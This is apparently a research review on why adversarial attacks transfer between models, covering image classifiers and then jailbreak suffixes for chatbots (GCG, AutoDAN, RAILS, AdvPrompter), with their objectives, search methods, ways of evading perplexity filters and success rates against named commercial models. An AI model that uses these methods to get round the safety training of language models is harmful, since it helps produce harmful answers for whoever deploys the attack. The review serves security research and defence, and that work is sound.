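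### Transfer where nothing is readable

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) produced nearly perfect transfer in a setting where readability could not affect the result. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap, and activating one partly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can push many features slightly so that their side effects add up.

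Their inputs were lists of numbers, each number counting as evidence for one class, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence. In one version, the network had to squeeze seven classes into two dimensions. Let $W_e$ be the matrix that does the squeezing and $w_j$ the direction the network uses to detect class $j$. The most efficient attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to

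$$W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

If another network has the same arrangement of directions, only rotated, the rotation cancels out of this product and the best attack is the same. Transfer should therefore depend on whether two networks arrange their features in the same way.

Stevinson and colleagues used the training data to control how similar the networks' arrangements were. When the inputs were independent of each other, networks with different random seeds settled on different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, the arrangements were partly similar and 33% transferred. A correlation that linked all the classes made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98% transferred. An attack counted only if the correct label, recalculated from the altered input, stayed the same, so the networks were making a shared mistake.

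The task is far simpler than recognising photographs. Stevinson and colleagues also found that small image classifiers with different seeds develop similar patterns of overlap, but their transfer figures come from the artificial task. They expect such attacks to generally lie off the data manifold, because natural data don't activate features in the combinations the attack needs.

Superposition may also explain why so many attacks look like noise. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that an attack changes its target feature by pushing many unrelated features that overlap with it. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, they counted about 126 active features for an ordinary photograph and 351 for one attacked with PGD. They also found indirect signs that adversarial training reduces superposition. If it does, an attacker would have less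 overlap to exploit and would have to change the relevant features directly, which people are more likely to recognise.

### Slightly robust source models

The gradients of adversarially trained classifiers tend to follow shapes that people recognise, a property called perceptually aligned gradients. An attack built on such a classifier should therefore look more meaningful than one built on an ordinary classifier. If visible meaning causes attacks to transfer, the more meaningful attack should also transfer better.

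Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that adversarially training the source model helps targeted attacks transfer, up to a point. Targeted attacks must produce one particular wrong label, and they usually transfer much worse than attacks that accept any wrong label. The source models were ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained against changes of different maximum sizes, where 0 means ordinary training. A size of 0.1, spread evenly over a photograph, shifts each pixel value by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. The researchers built attacks from 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly assigned wrong class, and let the attack change each pixel value by up to 16 levels.

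The table shows how often (%) other models gave the chosen wrong label with the loss function that worked best overall. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Target model | Ordinary source | Source robustness 0.1 | Source robustness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| Average of eight convolutional networks | 43.2 | 72.6 | 57.4 |
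| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

A robustness of about 0.1 worked best against convolutional networks, while the two transformers in the table were more vulnerable to attacks from the more robust source. The best value also depends on the loss function, since a robustness of 1 beat 0.1 on six of the eight convolutional networks with the standard cross-entropy loss. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), the same group's earlier work on CIFAR-10, found that a value of about 1/16 was best, and that the gain was large for targeted attacks but slight for untargeted ones.

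Springer and colleagues tested one explanation by altering a photograph until the source model's representation of it matched that of a different photograph. They then measured the similarity of the two photographs' representations in other models, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. In a network called Xception, the similarity was 0.46 with an ordinary source model, 0.59 with a robustness of 0.1 and 0.40 with a robustness of 5. The similarity rose and fell in the same way in other models. The slightly robust source model therefore seems to share more features with many ordinary models than those models share with each other.

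Springer and colleagues think that too much robustness hurts transfer because a very robust source model ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary models use. Its attacks leave those features intact, so an ordinary target model can still use them to classify the image correctly. This account fits a later finding in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) that adversarially trained models drop more features than ordinary ones, and that the dropped features interfere more with others. It also fits the results of attacks on target models with strong adversarial training, where the success rate kept rising as the source became more robust. The best source model apparently relies on the same features as the target.

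If attacks look more meaningful as the source model becomes more robust, then beyond the level of robustness that transfers best, they become more readable while fooling fewer ordinary models. That would be evidence against the idea that readability itself causes transfer. Springer and colleagues printed sample images but did not ask anyone what the images looked like, so the increase in readability is inferred from perceptually aligned gradients.

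### When the search method supplies the structure

The way an attacker represents changes to an image can also make the result look meaningful. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) represents the change as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a few coarse blocks up to single pixels, and optimises all the layers together. The finest layer alone could express any change, so the method doesn't limit which changes are possible, but in practice the search finds broad shapes instead of noise.

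*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) used this method to generate pictures from scratch by maximising CLIP's score for how well they matched a caption. It compared three versions of the search. Optimising the pixels directly produced noise. The second version used three CLIP models at once, shifted the picture at random and added noise during the search, which produced some structure but no coherent scene. The picture looked natural only with the layers added.

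In the middle version, the attacker requires only that the image work broadly, and the result is a partly meaningful picture. The rest of the improvement came from the layers, which favour natural-looking images. Fort and Whitaker also report that one CLIP model is enough to produce good pictures and that using three helps only slightly. However, their three models had the same architecture, and a more varied set might have produced more structure on its own.

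Fort and Lakshminarayanan give a small example in which visible structure and transfer occur together. They trained a classifier on several resolutions at once and, starting from plain grey, searched for an image that it would label "apple". The result looked like an apple, and both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one also labelled it "apple". Images built against either of those two networks got the intended label only from the network they were built against. But "apple" is the right label for an image that looks like an apple, so this is weak evidence about adversarial inputs. The images built against the adversarially trained network are more informative, because they showed suggestive patterns rather than noise and still did not transfer to the other networks. The comparison covers only two classes, apple and girl.

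Some recent methods assume that meaning helps transfer. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopts the layered search because unconstrained pixel changes rely on one model's quirks and transfer poorly. *TESSER* (2025), an attack built on vision transformers, concentrates changes on the informative parts of a picture. Its theoretical argument assumes that different models' gradients are more similar there.

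### People as the target

If images that fool many models contain features that people use, they should also influence people. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 participants, who had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog, after seeing a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). A rapid series of high-contrast patterns followed each picture to cut short further visual processing. The attack used ten source models and changed each pixel value by 32 levels out of 255, which is visible but does not alter what the picture shows. It succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two other models.

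People might make more mistakes just because the changes spoil the picture. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same perturbation turned upside down before it was added. The flipped version had almost the same statistics but changed the two outside models' predictions on fewer than 1.5% of images. Participants still made more errors with the real attack. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), from an overlapping team, probably uses the same data in its first experiment, which has the same design and the same number of participants in each group. There, the attack raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval).

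In another condition, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the attack's target class more often than chance in all three groups of pictures, so the perturbations did carry some information about that class.

However, Elsayed and colleagues also tailored the attack to human vision by placing a layer in front of each source model that blurred the picture roughly as the human eye does. When they removed this layer for the demonstration photograph of the cat, the result looked less like a dog. Some of the meaning people saw may therefore come from imitating human vision rather than from fooling many models.

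Veerabadran and colleagues later used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and gave people unlimited viewing time. In the most informative experiment, participants saw two versions of one photograph, each altered towards a different wrong class, and had to choose which looked more like, for example, a cat. When the changes were only 2 levels, they chose the version altered towards that class 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A neural network outside the ensemble did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was statistically reliable but much smaller than the effect on the network.

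They also checked whether the images that most swayed the outside network were the ones that most swayed people. Across three experiments the correlation was positive but weak, between 0.13 and 0.29. The link may be even weaker than this, because the calculation appears to combine all four sizes of change, and larger changes affect both people and networks more.

Visible structure seems to matter to people. Perturbations made with transformers had stronger edges than those made with convolutional networks, and participants found them more convincing. However, individual preferences were only weakly correlated with edge strength (0.16). The experiment also did not test whether perturbations with stronger edges transfer better between networks.

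Other psychologists disagree about how much people and networks have in common here. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often guess how a machine would label an adversarial image, even one that looked like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) attributed much of this to educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour and a short list of possible answers. When they controlled for these, agreement fell to near chance. People seldom agreed with the networks even on images selected because several networks confidently gave them the same label, so agreement among many models doesn't guarantee that an image means anything to a person.

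### Why the correlation does not run backwards

Images that fool many models can look more meaningful even if most of what the models share is invisible to people. Suppose a source model relies on 100 patterns, 40 of which other models share. People recognise 12 of the 100, including 10 of the shared 40. An attack that uses all 100 patterns looks mostly like noise, because people recognise only 12% of them. When the attacker adds more source models, the search drops the patterns that only one model uses. People recognise 10 of the remaining 40, or 25%, so the image looks more meaningful.

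In this example, recognisable patterns are also more likely to be shared (10 out of 12, compared with 30 out of 88 for the others). But an attacker who tried to improve transfer by using only recognisable patterns would have 10 shared patterns to work with instead of 40, so the attack could fool fewer models.

To find out whether real classifiers are like this, researchers would need to vary readability and transfer separately. Springer and colleagues' images would be an easy place to start, because they were made using source models with ten levels of robustness and the same limit on how much each image could change. Researchers could ask people which wrong class each image suggests, then check whether the answers predict transfer among images from equally robust models.

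## How well does unreadable text transfer between language models?

Gibberish suffixes can transfer between chatbots, sometimes very well, but their success depends heavily on the target model. The best-known study reported successful attacks on several commercial chatbots, while a later test on open models found that the same kind of suffix had no effect on some of them. Suffixes from newer search methods transfer better, but some of these methods also add a plain English instruction to the prompt. The one study that measured the instruction's effect found that it accounted for most of the improvement in transfer.

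### How an unconstrained search ends in gibberish

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It relies on the fact that a chatbot that starts its answer by agreeing will usually go on to comply. The attacker therefore doesn't have to specify the whole forbidden answer, and only looks for a suffix that makes an agreeing first phrase as probable as possible. If $q$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $t_1, \dots, t_k$ the tokens of the agreeing phrase, the attack is

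$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(t_i \mid q, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The loss is the negative of this sum, so a lower loss means that the source model is more likely to begin by agreeing. The phrase also restates the request, because otherwise the search might settle on a suffix that changes the subject, and the model would agree to something else, such as telling a joke. Zou and colleagues added up the losses over 25 requests and, for the transfer tests, over two or four source models, so that one suffix would work on many requests and models.

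The search starts from an arbitrary string of 20 tokens, tries many single-token replacements at each step and keeps the best. Unlike AutoDAN, it has no term that rewards readable text, and readable strings are extremely rare. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens. If about 30 tokens would read naturally at each point, fewer than $10^{30}$ of those strings are readable, or less than one in $10^{60}$. Moving between readable strings by changing one token at a time would also be difficult, because most single replacements break a sentence.

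The suffixes can be partly readable. One contained a clumsy but recognisable instruction to restate the request after an agreeing word, which is roughly what the objective rewards. Zou and colleagues had the impression, which they didn't measure, that suffixes built on more requests and more models were more likely to have such structure. Images built against many classifiers show a similar pattern.

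### The original transfer results

GCG worked well on the open chatbots used to build its suffixes. A suffix built on 25 requests succeeded on 98% of new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% to Llama-2-7B-Chat. To test transfer, Zou and colleagues built two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third on both Vicunas and two versions of Guanaco, another open model. They tried these on commercial chatbots with 388 new requests. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

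| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with a readable instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
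| Any of these four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row has the highest success rates, but there the attacker had four attempts at each request. No single suffix succeeded on GPT-4 more than 34.5% of the time. The scoring for PaLM-2 was even more lenient, because the model's answers varied and an attack counted as a success if any of eight answers complied.

Joining the suffixes helped a lot on GPT-3.5 but hurt on GPT-4, which more often responded with requests for clarification. Gibberish can therefore fail because the target model can't interpret the prompt, even if it would otherwise have complied. A well-written prompt should rarely have this problem.

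The choice of source model probably helped too. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues point out that attacks on image classifiers transfer unusually well between a model and another trained to imitate it. That might explain why suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked so much better on GPT-3.5 than on the two Claude models.

Zou and colleagues also recorded how transfer changed during the search that used four source models. In the first half, the loss fell sharply and success on the black-box targets rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success on the targets began to fall. This looks like overfitting to the source models, although the evidence is a single curve. The table may therefore understate what GCG can do, since they chose the suffix with the lowest source loss in each run. An attacker could instead check the suffix on a few spare models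 to decide when to stop, as Liu and colleagues did with images.

### Testing the suffixes on 13 open models

Meade and colleagues repeated the attack with three of the same sets of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They built three suffixes for each set and tried them on 13 open models. The test was easy in one respect, because they built and tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests. But they counted successes more strictly. Earlier work had searched the answers for stock refusal phrases, so a confused and rambling answer could count as a success. Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful answers, and reported the gain over the same requests without a suffix.

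The mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and Starling-7B-β. These models answered none of the test requests harmfully without a suffix, so a mean gain of zero implies that the suffixes never worked on them. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B.

The difference seems to be related to safety training. Six of the 13 models, from the Gemma, Llama2 and Starling families, had preference training, in which developers compare pairs of answers and train the model towards the better one. The other seven had mostly learned by imitating example answers. Suffixes transferred to these seven much more often, though not to all of them. OpenChat-3.5-7B, for example, still resisted some of the suffixes.

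Imitation can teach a model to refuse without teaching it to resist attacks. Meade and colleagues trained an unaligned Llama2-7B on the answers of the preference-trained Llama2-7B-Chat. Without an attack, the copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests, averaged over five test sets, so it looked about as safe as the original. But when they ran GCG directly on each model, it broke the copy within the first few steps, while the original was much harder to break.

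They then built suffixes on the six preference-trained models, individually and in pairs. None worked reliably on other preference-trained models. Even the 7B and 13B versions of Llama2, which differ mainly in size, were not vulnerable to each other's suffixes.

However, many of these suffixes barely worked on their own source models. Those built on Llama2-13B raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Of the three suffixes built on both Llama2 models together, two got no harmful answers from either. A suffix that fails on its source model has little effect to transfer, so the Llama2 result is partly due to the search not finding effective suffixes. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours and acknowledge that some had not converged.

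They reproduced part of the original study, with similar success rates on several open models, and their suffixes also transferred to GPT-3.5, though hardly to GPT-4. They claim that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, and that the ones it finds don't work consistently across models. They don't deny that such suffixes exist. The two studies are compatible because suffixes can do well on a handful of commercial chatbots, especially with several attempts, and still fail on many other models.

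### Relaxing the objective and widening the search

If GCG often fails even on its source model, a better search might improve transfer without making the text more readable. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, argue that GCG's objective is too strict because it requires one exact opening phrase, although a model could comply in other words or start with a different line break. The search then wastes effort forcing the source model into wording it is unlikely to produce, and the likely wording differs between models. This unnecessary restriction on the output shrinks the set of inputs that count as successful.

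The attack transferred better when it included a plain English instruction telling the model how to begin its answer and scored only the first few tokens of the opening phrase. With Llama-3-8B as the source model, average success on seven target models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%, and success on the source rose from 31.5% to 85.2%.

The effect of the scoring change depended on the target. When Yang and colleagues scored the whole phrase instead of its first two tokens, success fell from 85.2% to 71.8% on the source model and from 21% to 2.5% on Llama-2-7B, which was already a difficult target. It stayed at about 87% on Qwen2-7B, which has weaker safeguards.

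On average, though, nearly all the improvement came from the readable instruction. Transfer was 44.8% with the instruction and the old scoring, but only 14.1% with the new scoring and no instruction, which was lower than for ordinary GCG. The pattern was even clearer with Llama-2-7B as the source. Ordinary GCG achieved 20.5%, adding the instruction raised this to 49.3%, and making both changes gave 49.9%.

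Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, kept the same objective but changed how the search divides its steps. GCG refines a single string for 500 steps, whereas they ran ten short searches and continued only the four most promising, for the same total of 500 steps. They also gave extra weight to the requests that were hardest to break when choosing between strings. With Llama-2-7B as the source, the published average success rate over seven targets rose from 52.5% to 69.7% (the individual results average 68.7%). Success on the source rose even more, from 43.7% to 78.7%.

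Xiao and colleagues also put a readable instruction in the prompt, apparently for both the ordinary GCG attack and their own. Both groups used Llama-2-7B-Chat as a source, with the same test requests and the same automated judge, so their results can be compared on the five targets they share. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Target model | GCG, no instruction, Yang and colleagues | GCG with instruction, Yang and colleagues | GCG with instruction, Xiao and colleagues | Broad search with instruction, Xiao and colleagues |
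|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 25.3 | 81.7 | 72.2 | 86.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 18.7 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 32.3 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.0 | 15.5 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.3 | 78.2 | 43.3 | 80.5 |
| Average | 26.9 | 65.1 | 49.0 | 66.2 |

The broad search clearly outperformed GCG in Xiao and colleagues' own comparison, but did no better on average than GCG with an instruction in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The settings also differed in other ways, notably in that Yang and colleagues used garbled strings of 100 tokens, while Xiao and colleagues used 20.

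Neither group's main comparison included a control with the instruction but no gibberish. The original GCG study offers a rough substitute. A similar instruction alone succeeded on only 5.7% of requests to GPT-3.5 in that study, far below the 78% and 80.5% in the table, so the gibberish probably accounts for much of the success on that model. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4. The instruction alone succeeded 13.1% of the time in the original study, while Yang and colleagues' full attack reached 13.5% or 16.7%, depending on the source model. The two studies used different requests and versions of GPT-4, so this comparison is only suggestive.

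Both improved methods also did much better on their source models, so GCG's poor transfer can't be entirely due to overfitting. On models with strong safety training, GCG often underfits, and better optimisation improves results on both the source and the target. Still, no attack in the table succeeded more than 16% of the time on Gemma-7B, which belongs to one of the preference-trained families on which Meade and colleagues' suffixes failed.

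### Source models with different tokenizers

A more varied set of source models might also help, but this is difficult with GCG. GCG adds up the gradients of its source models, so they must share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and each family of models has its own. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, a method that doesn't use gradients. It replaces tokens at random and keeps the string with the lowest loss. RAILS tokenizes the string separately for each source model, so it can use any mixture of models.

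| Source models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen | 70.7 | 9.8 | 22.0 |
| Llama2 | 68.3 | 14.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9 | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |
| GCG, for comparison | 53.5 | 19.5 | 12.5 |

Combining models helped most on Gemini Pro, where the best mixture succeeded on 51.2% of requests, compared with 31.7% for the best single source. The benefit is less clear on GPT-4 Turbo. In Nurlanov and colleagues' main comparison, RAILS succeeds on 22.0% of requests on this model and 82.9% on GPT-3.5, but the two figures come from different mixtures. The mixture that did best on GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did worse than GCG on GPT-4 Turbo. All the RAILS percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 requests, in which case its best result on GPT-4 Turbo would be nine successes, and GCG's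 rate would correspond to eight.

RAILS also had more chances to succeed, because it tried up to 20 strings per request while GCG tried one. An experiment on Llama2 suggests that the extra attempts mattered less than how Nurlanov and colleagues chose the strings. Random search alone succeeded 42% of the time, about the same as GCG's 45%. The full method succeeded 80% of the time, and 78% when limited to a single attempt. Much of the improvement came from saving many strings during the search and checking which ones made the source model produce a fully harmful answer, since a low loss guarantees only a promising first phrase. The experiment measured success on the source model, so it doesn't show how much this selection helped transfer.

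Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the source model, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. This result fits the overfitting explanation well. Shortening a suffix restricts the attack without making it readable, so a constraint can improve transfer for reasons unrelated to meaning.

### Are the improved attacks still unreadable?

The optimised parts of these attacks are mostly unreadable. Yang and colleagues say that a filter that measures perplexity over short stretches of text would still catch their attack. Xiao and colleagues don't reward fluency. The strings from RAILS are garbled, but often contain fragments that a person can recognise, such as a request to play a role, a piece of computer code or a remark about the format of the answer. Nurlanov and colleagues tested these strings against a perplexity filter strict enough to block 5% of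 real users' prompts. The strings' success rate on Llama2 fell from 90% to 38%, so the filter blocked most of the successful ones but let a substantial minority through. GCG's success rate under the same filter was 14%.

A whole prompt can be more readable than its optimised part. The request itself is in plain English, and in two of the three newer attacks so is the instruction about how to begin the response. The success rates of these prompts therefore can't be credited to gibberish alone. The readable part mattered in the original study too. When GCG failed on some requests with GPT-3.5, a member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one and got nearly all of them to work.

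### Harmless gibberish that several models understand

One possible reason a garbled string built using one model also works on another is that it means something to both. Researchers have tested this with harmless prompts, where safety training doesn't complicate the results.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary instructions, collected 100 of Vicuna-7B's answers to each, and searched for a different prompt that would make the same answers likely. For an original prompt $p^{*}$ and a replacement $p$, they measured the difference by

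$$d(p^{*}, p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P(\cdot \mid p^{*})}\left[\log P(a \mid p^{*}) - \log P(a \mid p)\right]$$

where $a$ is an answer to the original prompt. The difference is zero if the model treats the two prompts identically. One of the originals was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4, which saw only the answers, guessed that the prompt had been "What leads to the creation of new stars?", and this scored 16.3. The search produced a garbled string containing the words "of stars", which scored 4.4. Vicuna therefore treated the gibberish as closer to the original than a sensible paraphrase. In the version of the search that started from GPT-4's guess, the garbled prompt beat the guess for 92% of the instructions.

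The garbled prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 3 on how well they addressed the original instruction. Vicuna-7B got the top grade on 71% of the prompts, Gemini Pro on 75%, GPT-4 on 62% and Claude 3 Haiku on 36%. In a separate test on the Pythia family, whose members differ only in size, prompts built on larger models transferred very well to smaller ones, but prompts built on smaller models transferred less well to larger ones.

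The other models could have been responding only to the topic words. The searches started from a readable guess, so words such as "stars" often survived, and a model that relied only on those might still give a decent answer. Melamed and colleagues tested whether the strange tokens had any effect by replacing one token at a time with a blank. They ran this test on the models that the prompts were built for, and it generally changed the model's behaviour more in the garbled prompts than in the originals. The strange tokens therefore matter for those models, but the test doesn't show whether they affected Gemini Pro.

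Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used a better control. They searched for garbled strings from which two source models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could both reconstruct a short passage. Then they gave these strings to five other models and asked plain English questions about the passages. One set of passages described things that don't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and another contained simple arithmetic problems. For comparison, they tested the original passages and versions with the words shuffled and stray punctuation added. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

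| Questions and models | Original text | Shuffled words | Garbled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, average of five other models | 98 | 54 | 80 |
| Invented facts, GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 |
| Arithmetic, average of five other models | 88 | 27 | 54 |
| Arithmetic, GPT-4o | 95 | 25 | 53 |

The shuffled passages contain all the original words, so spotting keywords can't explain why the garbled ones did so much better. The search must have added or preserved something else the other models could use, perhaps part of the original word order. Duan and colleagues say the models filter out irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. Plain English was still much more dependable, especially for arithmetic, where the answer depends on how the quantities relate.

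Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with normal answers. The resulting chatbots were about evenly matched with ones trained on readable instructions, winning between 47% and 52% of comparisons. This resembles Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks can learn real classes from apparently mislabelled photographs, but it is weaker evidence because the chatbots may have learned mostly from the answers. On a test of common-sense questions, a Llama-3-8B trained with no instructions scored 60%, compared with 58% for garbled instructions and 53% for readable ones.

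Shared meaning could also help explain why harmful strings transfer. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, found that a mostly nonsensical string built to make GPT-2 produce racist text did the same to another model, OPT-350M. GPT-2's representation of the string was close to its representations of racist sentences, so they suggest that such a string acts as a rough summary of the text it is meant to produce. The summary can be very rough, since a string built to promote the flat Earth theory was also close to sentences that rejected the theory, and sometimes led the model to reject it. The racist string contained one meaningful word, the name of a racial group, but that word alone did not have the same effect, so the nonsense around it also contributed.

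Unreadable prompts may transfer better when they are closer to readable text. According to *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), Rakotonirina and colleagues found in 2023 that the machine-generated prompts that transferred best contained a larger share of English words and depended less on word order. Those prompts were generated without a readability requirement, so the finding doesn't show that adding one would improve transfer.

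## Do readable prompts transfer better than unreadable ones?

In most direct comparisons, prompts that a program optimised to be readable transferred better than GCG's gibberish. The gap was sometimes very large, but every experiment also changed something besides readability, such as prompt length, the number of attempts or the search method. Gibberish has often transferred better than handwritten jailbreaks, so readable prompts don't have a general advantage.

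### Fluent suffixes from a gradient search

AutoDAN, the attack by Zhu and colleagues that rewards likely next tokens, has the same aim as GCG but writes its suffix from left to right, instead of swapping tokens in a string of fixed length. It ranks the candidates for each new token by a score with two terms:

$$\text{score}(x) = w \log p(t \mid q, a, x) + \log p(x \mid q, a)$$

Here $q$ is the request, $a$ is the suffix so far, $x$ is the candidate token and $t$ is the agreeing phrase that should open the answer. The first term is higher for tokens that make $t$ more likely, and the second is higher for tokens that are more likely to come next according to the model. Zhu and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 100. A token that raises the log-probability of $t$ by 0.02 therefore adds 2 to its score, which offsets being about seven times less likely as a continuation.

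They built suffixes on one source model, Vicuna-7B, using 25 requests. They did the same with GCG and a version of GCG that penalises high perplexity. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| | GCG | GCG with perplexity penalty | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the suffix | 287,884 | 1,143 | 12 |
| Success on Vicuna-7B, new requests | 96.4 | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| Success on GPT-3.5 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 66.1 |
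| Success on GPT-4 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 29.4 |

AutoDAN was somewhat weaker than GCG on the source model but much stronger on both targets. On GPT-3.5 it retained 75% of its source success rate, while GCG retained 17%. Zhu and colleagues reached the GPT models through Microsoft's Azure service, which filters prompts for harmful content before they reach the model. The filter put AutoDAN at a disadvantage, letting through only 79% of its prompts compared with 90% of GCG's, perhaps because harmful content is easier to detect in readable text. Among prompts that reached GPT-3.5, AutoDAN's success rate was 83% and GCG's was 19%.

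These rates are too high, because Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't open with a stock refusal. To check this method, two of them read 200 answers that each of three models gave to AutoDAN prompts. On GPT-3.5, the success rate was 73.0% by the automatic count and 56.8% by the human readers' count. On GPT-4, it fell from 23.5% to 10.5%, because GPT-4 often starts as if it will comply and then turns to something harmless. If the same correction applies to the main experiment, AutoDAN's 29.4% on GPT-4 falls to about 13%, which is still higher than GCG's rate of zero.

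GCG also did worse here than in Zou and colleagues' tests, where it had a success rate of about 34% on both GPT models with two Vicuna models as sources. Zhu and colleagues therefore claim only that readable prompts transfer better when the attacker has a single source model or little training data.

The pattern was similar when the attacker trained on only one request. AutoDAN's suffixes then worked on 77.6% of new requests to Vicuna-7B, compared with 44.0% for GCG's, although both had always worked on the training request. This is a gain in universality across requests rather than transfer across models, but overfitting could explain both. On Pythia-12B, however, GCG's suffixes generalised slightly better, working on 88.7% of new requests compared with 82.0% for AutoDAN's.

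### What the perplexity penalty shows

Lower perplexity evidently doesn't automatically improve transfer. The penalty cut the perplexity of GCG's suffixes by a factor of about 250, but their success rate fell from 16.7% to 12.2% on GPT-3.5 and rose from zero to 5.0% on GPT-4. If readability caused the better transfer, one might expect success to rise on both models.

But the penalised suffixes were still far from readable. Zhu and colleagues measured the perplexity of over 20,000 prompts from real users and found a median of 126, with only a tenth above 884. The penalised suffixes averaged 1,143. Examples of these suffixes contain strings of exclamation marks and broken words. The control therefore compares extreme gibberish with milder gibberish, and it can't rule out a benefit that appears only when the text makes sense.

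In a further test, Zhu and colleagues blocked any suffix with a perplexity above 884 before it reached the GPT models. One third of the penalised prompts passed the filter, and a quarter of those succeeded on GPT-3.5, about twice the rate for penalised prompts overall. None of those that passed succeeded on GPT-4. These numbers probably come from a handful of suffixes, so they are only weak evidence.

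Both versions of GCG also used suffixes that were always 20 tokens long, while AutoDAN's could grow and usually reached their highest success rate on the source model within 50 tokens. A longer suffix has room for more instructions, but Nurlanov and colleagues found that short garbled suffixes transferred better than long ones, so extra tokens might not have helped GCG.

The search order also differed. AutoDAN fixes each token before choosing the next, which might make its suffixes transfer better for a reason other than readability, such as a closer fit between each token and the request.

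An informative control would keep AutoDAN's search but turn down its readability term. Zhu and colleagues came close to this when they varied the weight $w$, and very large values produced unreadable text. But they measured the effect only on Vicuna-7B. The case for readability would be much stronger if a test showed that those unreadable suffixes transfer as badly as GCG's.

AutoDAN's suffixes were also harder to keep readable on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a better-defended source model. Suffixes with an average perplexity of 769 succeeded on 35.0% of new requests, while more readable ones, with a perplexity of about 200, had a success rate of only 10% to 11%. An attacker who requires fluent text may find few prompts that work on such a model in the first place.

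### Suffixes written for each request

Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained a language model to write a readable suffix tailored to each new request in a second or two. Training favours suffixes that make the source model agree to the request and to which a separate language model assigns high probability, so the objective resembles AutoDAN's.

The table shows results on the source model, Vicuna-13B, for requests that were not used to develop the attacks. When an attack gets ten tries, it counts as successful if any one of them works.

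| Attack | Perplexity | Success with one try (%) | Success with ten tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 104,750 | 29.4 | 81.2 |
| AutoDAN | 79 | 23.1 | 78.4 |
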